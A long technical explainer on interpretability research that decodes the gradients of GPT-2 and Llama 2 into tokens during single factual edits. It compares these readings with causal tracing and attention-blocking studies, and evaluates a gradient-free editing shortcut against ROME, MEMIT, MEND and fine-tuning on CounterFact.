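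If only $FF_2$ in the last layer changes, again without normalisation, $K$ reduces to the dot product of the two activation vectors times a table of dot products between token embeddings. The unwanted gain for "the" came from this table, where the entry for "Barcelona" and "the" is −1. In a full update, every other weight matrix adds its own table.

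## What the gradients of GPT-2 and Llama 2 say when one fact is changed

The algebra determines what an error vector looks like only at the top of a model. Katz and colleagues measured what happens to it further down in trained models. For their February 2024 preprint, they drew 100 random prompts from CounterFact, used each prompt's false replacement as the target, and ran them through several sizes of GPT-2 and the seven-billion-weight Llama2-7B. Each edit took one backward pass from a loss computed only on the prediction at the last token. They used plain gradient descent, without Adam's rescaling, and processed one prompt at a time, so each gradient came from a single edit.

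On about 84% of the prompts, GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 didn't produce the true answer before the edit. They usually continued with a word such as "a", "is" or "the". Most of the edits therefore didn't replace a fact the model had just stated. The Messi prompt is a clearer example of replacing a fact, because the model does answer "Barcelona".

The gradient of $FF_1$ reached its maximum rank, the number of tokens, more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last of every model. Once in a few dozen examples, the rank fell short by one or two because some inputs or error vectors were linearly dependent. In the last layer, the gradient had rank 1, as predicted.

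A gradient can have full rank even when most of its terms are tiny, because a vector of length 0.001 adds as much to the rank as a vector of length 1. Most of the error vectors in these edits were close to zero, so one or two of the six terms can make up nearly all of a rank-6 gradient.

### Messi in layer 14

Katz and colleagues tested whether the six error vectors accurately summarize all 4,096 neuron gradients of $FF_2$ in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium for the edit from "Barcelona" to "Paris". They decoded each neuron gradient separately and compared it with the six vectors by cosine similarity and by the overlap between their top 100 tokens.

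The algebra shows that every neuron's gradient is a mixture of the six vectors, but not in what proportions. The longest neuron gradients were nearly exact copies, up to sign, of the error vector at "for". Those of medium length also resembled it, and the shortest resembled only a vector of zeros.

The published table appears to show these neurons with the sign of the update, not of the gradient. The longest neuron gradient, with a length of 1.212, has "Paris" at the top of its ranking, although the error vector at "for" has "Paris" at the bottom. GELU never returns a value below about −0.17, and the error vector has a length of 0.165, so a neuron gradient that long requires an activation of about +7. A positive activation would leave "Paris" at the bottom. The medium-length examples, at 0.033, have "Paris" at the bottom in the table, which fits neurons with slightly negative activations.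 Both kinds of neuron still push the layer's output towards "Paris" on a rerun.

The table below gives the readings for the six prompt tokens, taken from the bottom of the ranking for $FF_2$ and from the top for $FF_1$.

| Prompt token | Length of error vector in $FF_2$ | Promoted through $FF_2$ | Input to $FF_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne | a comma, the |
| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É | fall, fish, wood |
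| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France | Cruz, McC, Esp |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain | Jr, Junior, Sr |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit | football, golf, alongside |
| for | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen | Team, team, a |

"Paris" occurs twice in some cells because GPT-2 has separate tokens for the word with and without a leading space. It is the top token at three of the six positions, and "France" is the top token at a fourth. The two largest error vectors in this layer, at "for" and "Messi", are equally long, but the one at "Messi" decodes to word fragments with no evident connection to the edit.

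In $FF_1$ too, the neuron gradients are visibly combinations of the six vectors. One of the neuron gradients with the largest norms decodes to "Football", "Jr" and "Team", words that come from the vectors at "plays", "Messi" and "for". Another has "Jr", "Junior" and "Sr" at the bottom of its token ranking, so it contains the "Messi" vector with its sign reversed.

### Where "VIDIA" comes from

The shortest neuron gradients of $FF_2$, with a length of about 0.001, also decode to a consistent set of words. A comma, "the" and "and" are at the top, and "VIDIA", "advertisement" and then "Magikarp", "Dialogue" or "Companies" are at the bottom. Katz and colleagues got the same commas and articles at the top, and "VIDIA", "advertisement" and "Companies" at the bottom, when they decoded a vector of zeros. The words at the bottom are normally read as the ones that training promotes, but these probably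 don't reflect training on Messi and Paris.

The cause lies in the final normalisation, which is part of the logit lens. For GPT-2 it is

$$\text{ln}_f(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ prevents division by zero. If $x$ is zero, the fraction is zero and the output is $\beta$. The lens then ranks the vocabulary by how well each token's embedding matches $\beta$, so the ranking is the same for every prompt and edit.

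$\beta$ can determine most of the ranking even when the vector isn't exactly zero. Normalisation usually cancels out a vector's length, but when the variance is small compared with $\varepsilon$, the division doesn't scale the vector up to full size. For 1,024 entries that average about zero, a vector of length 0.165 keeps 85% of its normal influence on the reading. The error vector at "plays" has a length of 0.026 and keeps 25%. At a length of 0.001, a vector keeps 1%, and $\beta$ almost entirely determines the ranking.

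The artefact would have been harder to spot in an edit about Pikachu. "Magikarp" is the name of a Pokémon, so it would have looked like a meaningful result.

Katz and colleagues propose the normalised logit lens as a remedy. One divides the vector by its own length before decoding it:

$$\text{NLL}(x)=\text{LL}\!\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

In GPT-2 medium, a vector of length 1 keeps over 99% of its normal influence, so $\varepsilon$ no longer matters. On the Messi edit, the method replaced many of the "VIDIA" cells with words related to "Paris", including cells in the "ion" column. It can't recover anything from the last layer's error vectors at positions before "for", because those vectors are exactly zero and have no direction to decode.

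Rescaling makes a negligible vector as legible as an important one. If a clear "Paris" appears at a position whose error vector is almost zero, the corresponding update hardly alters the weights. Katz and colleagues therefore colour each cell of their tables by the vector's original length, and readers need to interpret the words together with that colour.

Llama 2 shouldn't have this problem, because its RMSNorm has no $\beta$. Changing a vector's length multiplies every token's score by the same positive number and leaves the order unchanged, so length can't be the reason when a reading from Llama 2 makes no sense.

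### Pikachu, from "Pokémon" to "music"

The longest sequence of readings comes from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The prompt is "Pikachu is a type of", the model's answer is "Pokémon" and the target is "music". Katz and colleagues printed the most suppressed and the most promoted token for every second layer. At the last position, "of", the most promoted token is "music" in 19 of these 24 layers, namely layer 8 and all those from 12 to 46. In three of the lower layers, it is "tick".

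The suppressed end of the ranking changes more between layers than the promoted end. It starts with "Pokémon" in the top layers and changes to "Character", "warrior" and "Avatar" further down, then to "mammals", "Horses" and "dragons" in layers 22 to 14. Most of these are categories that Pikachu might belong to. The error that returns through the individual layers must therefore be large enough to change the suppressed tokens, though it leaves the promoted ones in place. If the copy of the first error vector that reaches every layer outweighed everything else, both ends of the ranking would stay as they were at the top.

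At the earlier positions, "music" is the most promoted token in 9 of the 144 printed cells. Dividing each vector by its length raises the count to 36. Words related to music also appear. At "achu", the end of Pikachu's name, the promoted tokens include "Vinyl" and "CDs" in layers 20 and 18, and "Moz" in layers 12 to 6, which might be the start of "Mozart" or equally of "Mozilla".

Rescaling does not change the readings at "of" in the bottom four printed layers. Short vectors explain many of the odd tokens in the upper part of this table, but not those at the bottom.

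### Eddy Cue and Lionel Messi in Llama 2

With Llama 2, Katz and colleagues changed the answer to "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC". At the last position, "Apple" is the most suppressed token in all eight printed layers from 16 to 30. "BBC" is the third most promoted token, behind an empty token that ranks first throughout the upper layers.

The paper doesn't explain the empty token. Its embedding might be unusually long, or it might point away from that of "Apple", so that any move away from "Apple" raises its score. Either way, an automatic check that recorded only the most promoted token would have counted this edit as a failure. A person reading the whole table wouldn't, because in layers 16 to 24 "BBC" is the most promoted token both at "ue", the end of Cue's name, and at "is". In the next printed layer down, the most promoted token at "ue" is "Televis".

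The Messi edit looks much the same in Llama 2. At "for", "Paris" is the second most promoted token, after the empty token, from layer 16 upwards, and "Barcelona" is the most suppressed from layer 18. "Argentina", the model's second most likely continuation, is also suppressed in layers 28 and 30. Llama 2 splits the name differently from GPT-2, so the last token of the name is "i". At that token, "France" is the most promoted in the five printed layers from 14 to 22. In three of these layers, the table cuts off the second most promoted token at "Pa", which is presumably "Paris".

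Below layer 14, both tables consist mostly of fragments in several languages. At "for", layers 10 to 14 promote the empty token followed by "iella", "reactjs" and "yt". The longest error vectors in the Eddy Cue edit are in the first few layers at the end of his name, where the lens again fails to decode the update and the promoted tokens include "ores" and "Sans".

### Ranks over all 100 edits

Katz and colleagues also recorded the target's rank for every edit, in case their few tables were a lucky selection. In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, the error vectors at the last position ranked the target among the least probable tokens in most layers, and an update promotes the tokens at that end of the ranking. The result was weaker in the first few layers. In GPT-2 XL, they also measured the other positions, grouped by their role in the prompt. The target generally ranked as improbable there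 too, but less consistently in the first layers and in the very last ones, where the lengths of the error vectors approach zero.

These curves support a weaker claim than the tables do. Katz and colleagues express each rank as a fraction of the vocabulary so that they can compare models with different vocabularies. A target 1% from the end of the scale still has about 500 tokens ahead of it in GPT-2 and 320 in Llama 2. Chance would put it around the middle, so this position is far from chance, but the target wouldn't appear among the top three tokens. Llama 2's curve can therefore stay close to the end of the scale even though its lower layers are hard to read in the two examples.

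In the later layers, the model's original answer is towards the suppressed end, but not as close to it as the target is to the opposite end. This is expected from the formula for the first error vector, in which no other token can outweigh the target. The model answered 84% of the 100 prompts wrongly, so this curve largely tracks the suppression of words like "a" and "the" rather than names like "Barcelona".

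Katz and colleagues separated out the prompts that the models had answered correctly, and report that this changed only one result, the rank of the original answer in the inputs to $FF_1$. This rank improved gradually over the first half of the layers for correct answers, but was roughly constant from early on for function words. This pattern comes from the forward pass and resembles earlier findings with the logit lens.

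### The early layers

The readings fail in two different ways, and the normalised lens fixes only one of them. There is fairly strong evidence that short vectors don't explain every failure. Rescaling doesn't help the lowest layers in the Pikachu edit, vector length can't affect the ranking in Llama 2, and some of the least legible vectors are among the longest.

The lens is the more likely cause. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that training fits the unembedding matrix only to the final layer's output. According to *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026), decoding a vector directly amounts to treating all later layers as if they left it unchanged. Katz and colleagues leave open whether the gradients of early layers occupy the same space as those of later ones or need a further transformation before they can be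 decoded. They used the original logit lens because they saw no wide agreement on which transformation to use.

An update can still be effective when its tokens make no sense, because backpropagation takes the later layers into account. When the update at the end of Eddy Cue's name reads as "ores" or "Sans", the later layers may well turn that change into a push towards "BBC", even though the tokens don't show it.

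### What was there to discover

Some of these results were almost inevitable. The loss puts "Paris" directly into the last layer's gradient, so finding it there shows nothing about how GPT-2 stores facts. It does confirm that the simplifications in the derivation do little harm in practice.

The target's persistence at the last position is an empirical finding, but it is less surprising than the tables suggest. In an untrained model whose layers add very little to the stream, the copy of the first error vector would probably be enough to keep the target legible at every layer. The measurements show that in trained models, whose layers contribute a great deal, the error returning through those layers usually doesn't obscure the copy. Katz and colleagues don't report the same test on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the persistence is due to training.

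The results at the earlier positions depend more on the trained weights. The first error vector cannot get from "by" to "ue" unchanged, yet "BBC" ranks first at "ue" in five printed layers of Llama 2. The token "music" ranks first at the first letter of "Pikachu" in six printed layers of GPT-2 XL, and the curves for GPT-2 XL show the same tendency over 100 edits. These results are the best reason to think the Backward Lens detects something about trained models as well as displaying a formula.

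Related tokens can appear in a gradient because their embeddings are similar. In the smallest GPT-2, editing the completion of "Obama grew up in" to "Paris" produces "Macron", the surname of the French president, in some cells. If the embeddings of "Macron" and "Paris" are similar, any vector that promotes one will promote the other to some extent, so the appearance of "Macron" doesn't show that training also updates what the model knows about France. Godey and Artzi see this effect at the output layer alone, before any transformer layer is involved. They followed the gradient for "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907" through the output matrix of GPT-2 models. With "Wayne" as the target, spelling variants and fragments of the name received almost as much of the gradient as the target. With "May" as the target, the gradient also reinforced "Shall", "Might", "Must", "Mayhem" and "Maya". These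 words are unrelated to the month, but the token "May" is also a verb and the beginning of other words, and its embedding reflects those uses.

Similar embeddings explain "France" less well in Llama 2's Messi edit. A vector made up mostly of the embedding of "Paris" should promote "Paris" more than "France", unless the embedding of "France" is considerably longer. Yet at the end of Messi's name, "France" ranks above "Paris" in several consecutive printed layers, while the word at "for" is "Paris". Attention may be changing the promoted word from the city to the country as it carries the error back to the person's name, but the evidence for this is a single prompt. Katz and colleagues don't count how often related words appear across the 100 edits, or compare them with the themes people would find in random vectors, as Geva and colleagues did for MLP values. Without such a count, it is easy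 to notice "France" and ignore "Libya", which comes from the same layer of the GPT-2 medium edit.

### Newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, and nobody appears to have published these token readings for a more recent model, although Katz and colleagues made their code public. The closest work is *Causal Path Alignment* (2025), which tracks gradients through 100 factual edits on GPT-2 XL and on Qwen2.5 7B, a newer model from Alibaba. It measures the length of the gradient vectors at each layer and position, which adds evidence about where the error goes. It doesn't decode the vectors into words, so it doesn't test whether the error can still be read.

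Other recent studies decode something other than gradients. Cui and colleagues study a wide range of newer models, but they read the weights themselves after passing them through an average of the later layers' effects. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, decode the difference between Qwen3.5-4B before and after fine-tuning to look for hidden behaviours planted in the model. This difference accumulates over many updates, so it can't show whether the gradient of one example would still decode to its target.

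## Whether facts are written where they are recalled

The tokens in a gradient show the content of an update, but not which layers and token positions receive most of it. Katz and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 XL over their 100 CounterFact edits. They grouped each prompt's tokens by their role in the sentence and averaged the length of the error vectors in each group at each layer. Most of the averages are close to zero, but the error vectors are long at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the 48 layers. The paper's appendix puts this second peak nearer the middle. In an edit that changed the completion of "Ipod Nano, developed by" from "Apple" to "BMW", for example, the longest vectors were at "Pod".

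One token's contribution to a gradient matrix is the outer product of the error vector and the layer's input, so its size is the product of their lengths. The two lengths showed no correlation, so the error vector's length alone doesn't give the size of a weight change. But where the error vectors are almost zero, a single update hardly changes the weights.

Katz and colleagues suggest that the changes at the subject's last token may alter the information that attention later carries from there to the end of the prompt. The idea comes from recall experiments, in which researchers interfere with a model while it answers, without changing its weights.

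### Corrupting the subject and restoring one vector

Meng and colleagues call their method causal tracing. It runs the same prompt through the model three times. The first run is an ordinary one on a fact the model knows, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the software saves every internal vector. The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the normal spread of embedding values, so that the model loses much of its information about the subject. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single saved vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish. The vector's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer that it recovers:

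$$\text{IE} = \hat p_{\text{restored}}[\text{Seattle}] - \hat p_{\text{noisy}}[\text{Seattle}]$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the prompt's last token also had strong effects in the final layers, as expected, since the model reads its prediction from there. Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

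A restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, and later layers process it further, so its effect doesn't show which layer is responsible. The researchers then restored a vector as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The effect of the early vectors must therefore depend on the MLPs in the middle layers. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such transition. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention in the higher layers copies the result to the last token.

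The layer numbers are less precise than they look, because researchers often restore the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues varied how many they restored in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. With a window of ten layers, the strongest effects for individual facts clustered around layers 5 and 24. With smaller windows, the clusters moved towards layers 1 and 28. This shift is mostly an edge effect, because a window centred on layer 1 covers only five layers while one centred on layer 5 covers ten, which gives layer 5 an advantage. The peak at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL doesn't have this problem, because it comes from restoring single vectors.

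### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between tokens instead of restoring vectors. If the last token cannot attend to the subject in certain layers, no information can pass directly between them in those layers. The researchers set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly.

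Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. These figures are somewhat inflated because GPT models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. With the first token left visible, the largest drop for the subject was 40%, and the effect of blocking the relation still peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

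Geva and colleagues also decoded the vector at the subject's last token with the logit lens. In layer 40, "Iron Man" produced "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position lowered the share in layer 40 by about 88% on average, whereas switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

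In one of their examples, about the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the lens shows "Jr" and "Sr" in layer 25 of 48, and "Hockey" and "NHL" only by layer 35. In the gradient readings for Messi, the $FF_1$ input at "Messi" also decoded to "Jr", "Junior" and "Sr" at a similar relative depth, layer 14 of GPT-2 medium's 24. As far as the lens can show, then, the imprint in that layer copies a vector that identifies "Messi" as a man's name but not yet as a footballer's.

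The last step is to extract one answer from this information about the subject. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so attention wasn't simply copying that vector's top token. When the researchers gave later attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

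Their account of recall therefore has three steps. Early MLP layers enrich the subject's last token with related information, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the answer from the subject.

Attention layers may also store some of the facts they extract. In 30.2% of the successful extractions, the weights of some attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) already linked a token of the subject to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". A gradient map of the MLP layers cannot show changes to those weights.

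### Comparing the maps

All three studies used GPT-2 XL, so their results can be set side by side.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Subject's tokens | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Length of error vectors | Long in the early layers | Long around the second quarter |
| Meng and colleagues | Probability recovered by restoring vectors | Strongest at layer 15, mainly through MLPs | Strong in the final layers |
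| Geva and colleagues | Probability or related words lost by blocking | Early MLPs add related words | The relation arrives first, then the answer in the upper layers |

The maps match best at the subject's tokens. A single update makes large changes there in roughly the layers where the MLPs contribute to recall, although the strongest traced vector comes slightly after the first quarter of the layers.

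The match is weaker at the last token. The error vectors there are longest around layers 12 to 24, but the attention heads that link subjects to answers are mostly in layers 24 to 45. Training therefore makes some of its largest changes at "for" in layers before "Barcelona" would normally have arrived there. This may be because later attention layers use the vector at "for" to select information from the subject, so a small change to it could alter what they extract. Katz and colleagues didn't test this.

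The two measures differ most for the relation words, whose error vectors are close to zero even though blocking them lowers the model's probability for the answer by a third or more. Blocking removes everything the last token gets directly from a word such as "plays", while an error vector measures the effect of changing the word's vector very slightly, so a model can depend on the word and still be insensitive to small changes in its vector.

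Geva and colleagues also chose prompts that the model answers correctly, whereas Katz and colleagues' models answered most of their prompts incorrectly. When Katz and colleagues looked at the correct answers separately, some results changed, but the map of error vectors wasn't among them. If the map looks much the same whether or not the model produces the fact, it is hard to read as a map of where the model stores facts. This isn't conclusive, because a model that continues "plays for" with "a" instead of the club's name may still know the club.

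### What a large gradient measures

Suppose the logit for "Barcelona" depends on two internal numbers, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{logit} = 10u + 0.5v, \qquad u=0,\quad v=8$$

The logit of 4 comes entirely from $v$, so setting $v$ to zero would remove it and setting $u$ to zero would have no effect. But the derivative with respect to $u$ is 10, and with respect to $v$ it is only 0.5. If training lowers this logit, a gradient step will move $u$ twenty times as far as $v$, and the change in $u$ will have 400 times the effect on the logit. The model can therefore stop answering "Barcelona" while $v$, the original source of that answer, stays almost unchanged.

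Geva and colleagues make the same distinction between sensitivity, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small change, and salience, which is how much an input contributes. To estimate salience, they multiply each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of the activation. In the example, this gives 0 for $u$ and 4 for $v$.

In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues' salience scores showed that the subject's tokens mattered until about two thirds of the way through the layers. The relation words mattered in the first few layers, and then the last token gradually came to matter most. This pattern fits the blocking experiments better than the lengths of the error vectors do. But the multiplication may not explain the whole difference, because Geva and colleagues differentiated the logit of the model's own answer, while Katz and colleagues differentiated the loss on a false one. The salience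 scores also add up to one within each layer, so they are useful for comparing tokens but not layers.

Normalisation is another reason to be careful with the early layers, because it makes error vectors longer where the residual stream is short. The stream usually grows as layers add to it, so some of the length of the early error vectors may come from normalisation alone.

A small gradient doesn't show that a fact is absent, either. Training a model on an answer it already predicts with high confidence produces only tiny error vectors. A network with random weights contains no facts about football, but it will generally produce a gradient in every layer.

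Gradients have had limited success at locating facts in published comparisons by Meng and colleagues, who found causal tracing more informative than integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Meng and colleagues also tested Knowledge Neurons, an editing method that uses gradients to choose which neurons to change. After its edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 28.7% of CounterFact prompts, up from 22.2%. The method may have chosen the wrong neurons or changed the right ones badly.

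### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used editing to check their conclusions from causal tracing. They applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the subject's last token. Generalisation to reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

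Hase and colleagues asked whether the agreement also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each with ROME at nine layers. Their main measure was the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. If editing a fact works better where the model stores it, edits should score higher at layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

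Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than edits failing at the last layer. Scores at the other layers hardly varied, which left little for tracing to predict. The objection still holds on reworded prompts, which are a fairer test because success on them varied more for other reasons. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage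 points.

The result also held in GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero. They got almost the same result for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would expect location to matter most. They then changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a prompt with a noisy subject. The last of these closely resembles causal tracing, and it was where tracing helped most. Even there, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance in rewrite scores, the highest figure across all tasks and four editing methods.

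Both sets of results can be true. Tracing averaged over many facts points to a sensible range of layers, but the trace of a single fact doesn't help to choose a better layer for editing it. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing identified the importance of the subject's last token. They explain why it doesn't help to choose a layer by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch between locating and editing as their reason for studying how models retrieve facts.

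An update towards "Paris" can also override "Barcelona" without removing it. The large changes at the last token of the prompt seem especially likely to do this. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME to tokens after the subject, the edits generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both. The activations at "for" are probably similar in many prompts that end in "plays for", so a change tied to them could easily affect what the model says about other footballers. In Katz and colleagues' own trials on GPT-2 XL, editing worked best at layers 30 to 40, well above both peaks in their map, so the longest error vectors don't mark the best layers to edit.

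### Recall in newer models

The roles of MLPs and attention in recall may be partly specific to GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek. In the Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs to recall at the subject's last token, the reverse of the result for GPT-2 XL. The paper also criticises the earlier freezing test for leaving too much of attention's influence in place, and instead blocks each module's output directly. If the finding holds, examining only the MLP gradients of a Qwen model would cover the right token but miss the early attention layers, which contribute most to recall there.

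## Writing an answer into a layer without computing a gradient

Even when "Paris" can be read from an update, it could be a by-product, and something else in the gradient could be what makes the update work. To test this, Katz and colleagues built an update from only the activations at the prompt's last token and the embedding of the target. They then checked whether GPT-2 XL gave the new answer. They call the method forward pass shifting because it needs no backward pass.

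### The method

The experimenter picks one MLP layer and a learning rate, then runs the model once on the prompt, for example "Lionel Messi plays for". During this run the software saves $x_n$, the activations that enter $FF_2$ at "for". In GPT-2 XL these are 6,400 numbers, one for each neuron. The software then looks up the target's embedding $d_t$ and adds the outer product of the two vectors to the layer's second matrix:

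$$FF_2 \leftarrow FF_2 + \eta\,x_n^{\top} d_t$$

Every neuron that was active at "for" gets a copy of "Paris" in its output weights, scaled by its activation.

A real gradient step includes a term for every token position. The shortcut keeps only the term for the last position and replaces the negative error vector with $d_t$. Even at the top of the model, this substitution is an approximation, because it omits the part of the error vector that makes "Barcelona" less likely. In lower layers, the shortcut also ignores any error backpropagated through the layers above.

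In the three-token example, the true gradient step raised "Paris" from 10% to 15.3% and "the" from 20% to 25.8%. With the same activations and learning rate, the shift moves the final vector by (0, 0.425), which raises "Paris" to 14.5% and lowers "the" to 19.0%. "Barcelona" also falls, from 70% to 66.5%, but only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Katz and colleagues first compared the shift with single steps of plain gradient descent and of Adam on 50 CounterFact edits. For each edit, they searched for the smallest learning rate that made the target the model's top prediction. This rate varied less for the shift than for gradient descent, probably because an error vector's length depends on the prompt, while a token's embedding always has the same length. They also measured each edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.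 The shift raised perplexity less than gradient descent or Adam in the earlier layers, and all three raised it by the same amount in the later layers.

### A thousand edits

The main test used 1,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, and three accuracy scores. Efficacy is how often the target becomes the top prediction for the edited prompt, and the paraphrase score is the same measure for a reworded prompt. The neighbourhood score is the model's accuracy on CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects. Higher is better for all three. They are stricter than the scores in Meng and colleagues' tests, which required only that one answer be more probable than another.

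The shift competed with fine-tuning and three specialised editors. ROME works at the subject's last token. It uses gradient descent to find an output vector $v$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes $FF_2$ so that the activations $k$ at that token produce exactly $v$:

$$FF_2 \leftarrow FF_2 + \frac{(kC^{-1})^{\top}\,(v-k\,FF_2)}{kC^{-1}k^{\top}}$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $k^{\top}k$ over a sample of ordinary text. Its inverse steers the edit away from activation patterns that many prompts share.

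*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEMIT, which also solves for a desired output vector but spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-2 XL these are layers 13 to 17, according to *CollabEdit* (2024). MEMIT was designed to insert thousands of facts at once, so a test of single edits doesn't measure what it does best.

MEND starts from an ordinary gradient and alters its input and error vectors with small networks trained beforehand on many edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this design to models that process images as well as text.

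| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.21 | 93.56 |
| Forward pass shifting, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.55 | 6.02 | 93.66 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100 | 46.1 | 5.59 | 103.42 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.91 | 137.38 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 10.98 | 93.60 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.73 | 94.96 |

The 99.4% efficacy is the shift's least informative score. Layer 35 is almost three quarters of the way through the model, and adding enough of the "Paris" embedding to the residual stream that late should make the model answer "Paris" to almost any prompt.

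The paraphrase and neighbourhood scores test the account better, because the method does not target them. On both, the shift's scores are close to those from fine-tuning the same layer. The difference in neighbourhood scores is within sampling error for 1,000 edits. The 4.55-point difference on paraphrases is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real but small. Fine-tuning layer 0 gives quite different scores (96.37% efficacy, 7.46% on paraphrases and 10.12% on neighbourhood prompts), so not every successful edit would show this resemblance.

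This is good evidence that, in a late layer, the target's embedding and the last token's activations are enough to reproduce most of what fine-tuning achieves on these prompts. It is weaker evidence that real updates work through the target's embedding alone. A stricter test would remove that embedding from a real gradient and check whether the edit fails, but Katz and colleagues don't report one. Their fine-tuning baseline also follows a published benchmark implementation, so it may not be the single plain gradient step that the shift approximates.

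Katz and colleagues tried layers 30 to 40 and learning rates from 0.14 to 0.26, and chose layer 35 and a rate of 0.24 because these gave the best results on this same benchmark. The shift's scores are therefore somewhat inflated. The ranking in the paper's appendix also somewhat favors the shift. It ties the shift with ROME for the best efficacy after excluding methods that badly degrade the model's writing, defined as those with an n-gram entropy below 620. N-gram entropy measures how varied the word pairs and triples in generated text are. Fine-tuning layer 35 has perfect efficacy but is excluded with a score of 618.5, while the shift is included with 622.45. This matters little for a test of a mechanism, and the paper presents the method as a case study, not as a rival to existing editors.

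### The damage to related prompts

The unedited model gets 11.21% of the neighbourhood prompts right, and the shift lowers this to 6.02%. That is a loss of nearly half of its correct answers, compared with under 3% for ROME. The true damage may be larger, because the score doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another. For example, if the unedited model continues a prompt about another footballer with "a" and the edited one continues it with "Paris", both answers count as wrong.

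*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a measure that would detect such changes. The researchers hand-edited one rank-1 part of an MLP's second matrix to make a small model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. They compared the edited model's full probability distributions with the original's on the 20 tokens on either side of each place where that part mattered and, separately, on text where it played no role.

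The shift raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by only 0.1%, compared with 10.5% for fine-tuning the same layer. (ROME's high average has a standard deviation of 786, so a few edits must have badly damaged the model.) Like a gradient step, the shift affects other prompts only to the extent that their activations resemble those of the edited prompt. Prompts about other footballers probably have similar activations and most Wikipedia sentences don't, which would explain why the update ruins half the neighbouring answers but barely affects Wikipedia text. Katz and colleagues also suggest that shared activation patterns cause the low neighbourhood score.

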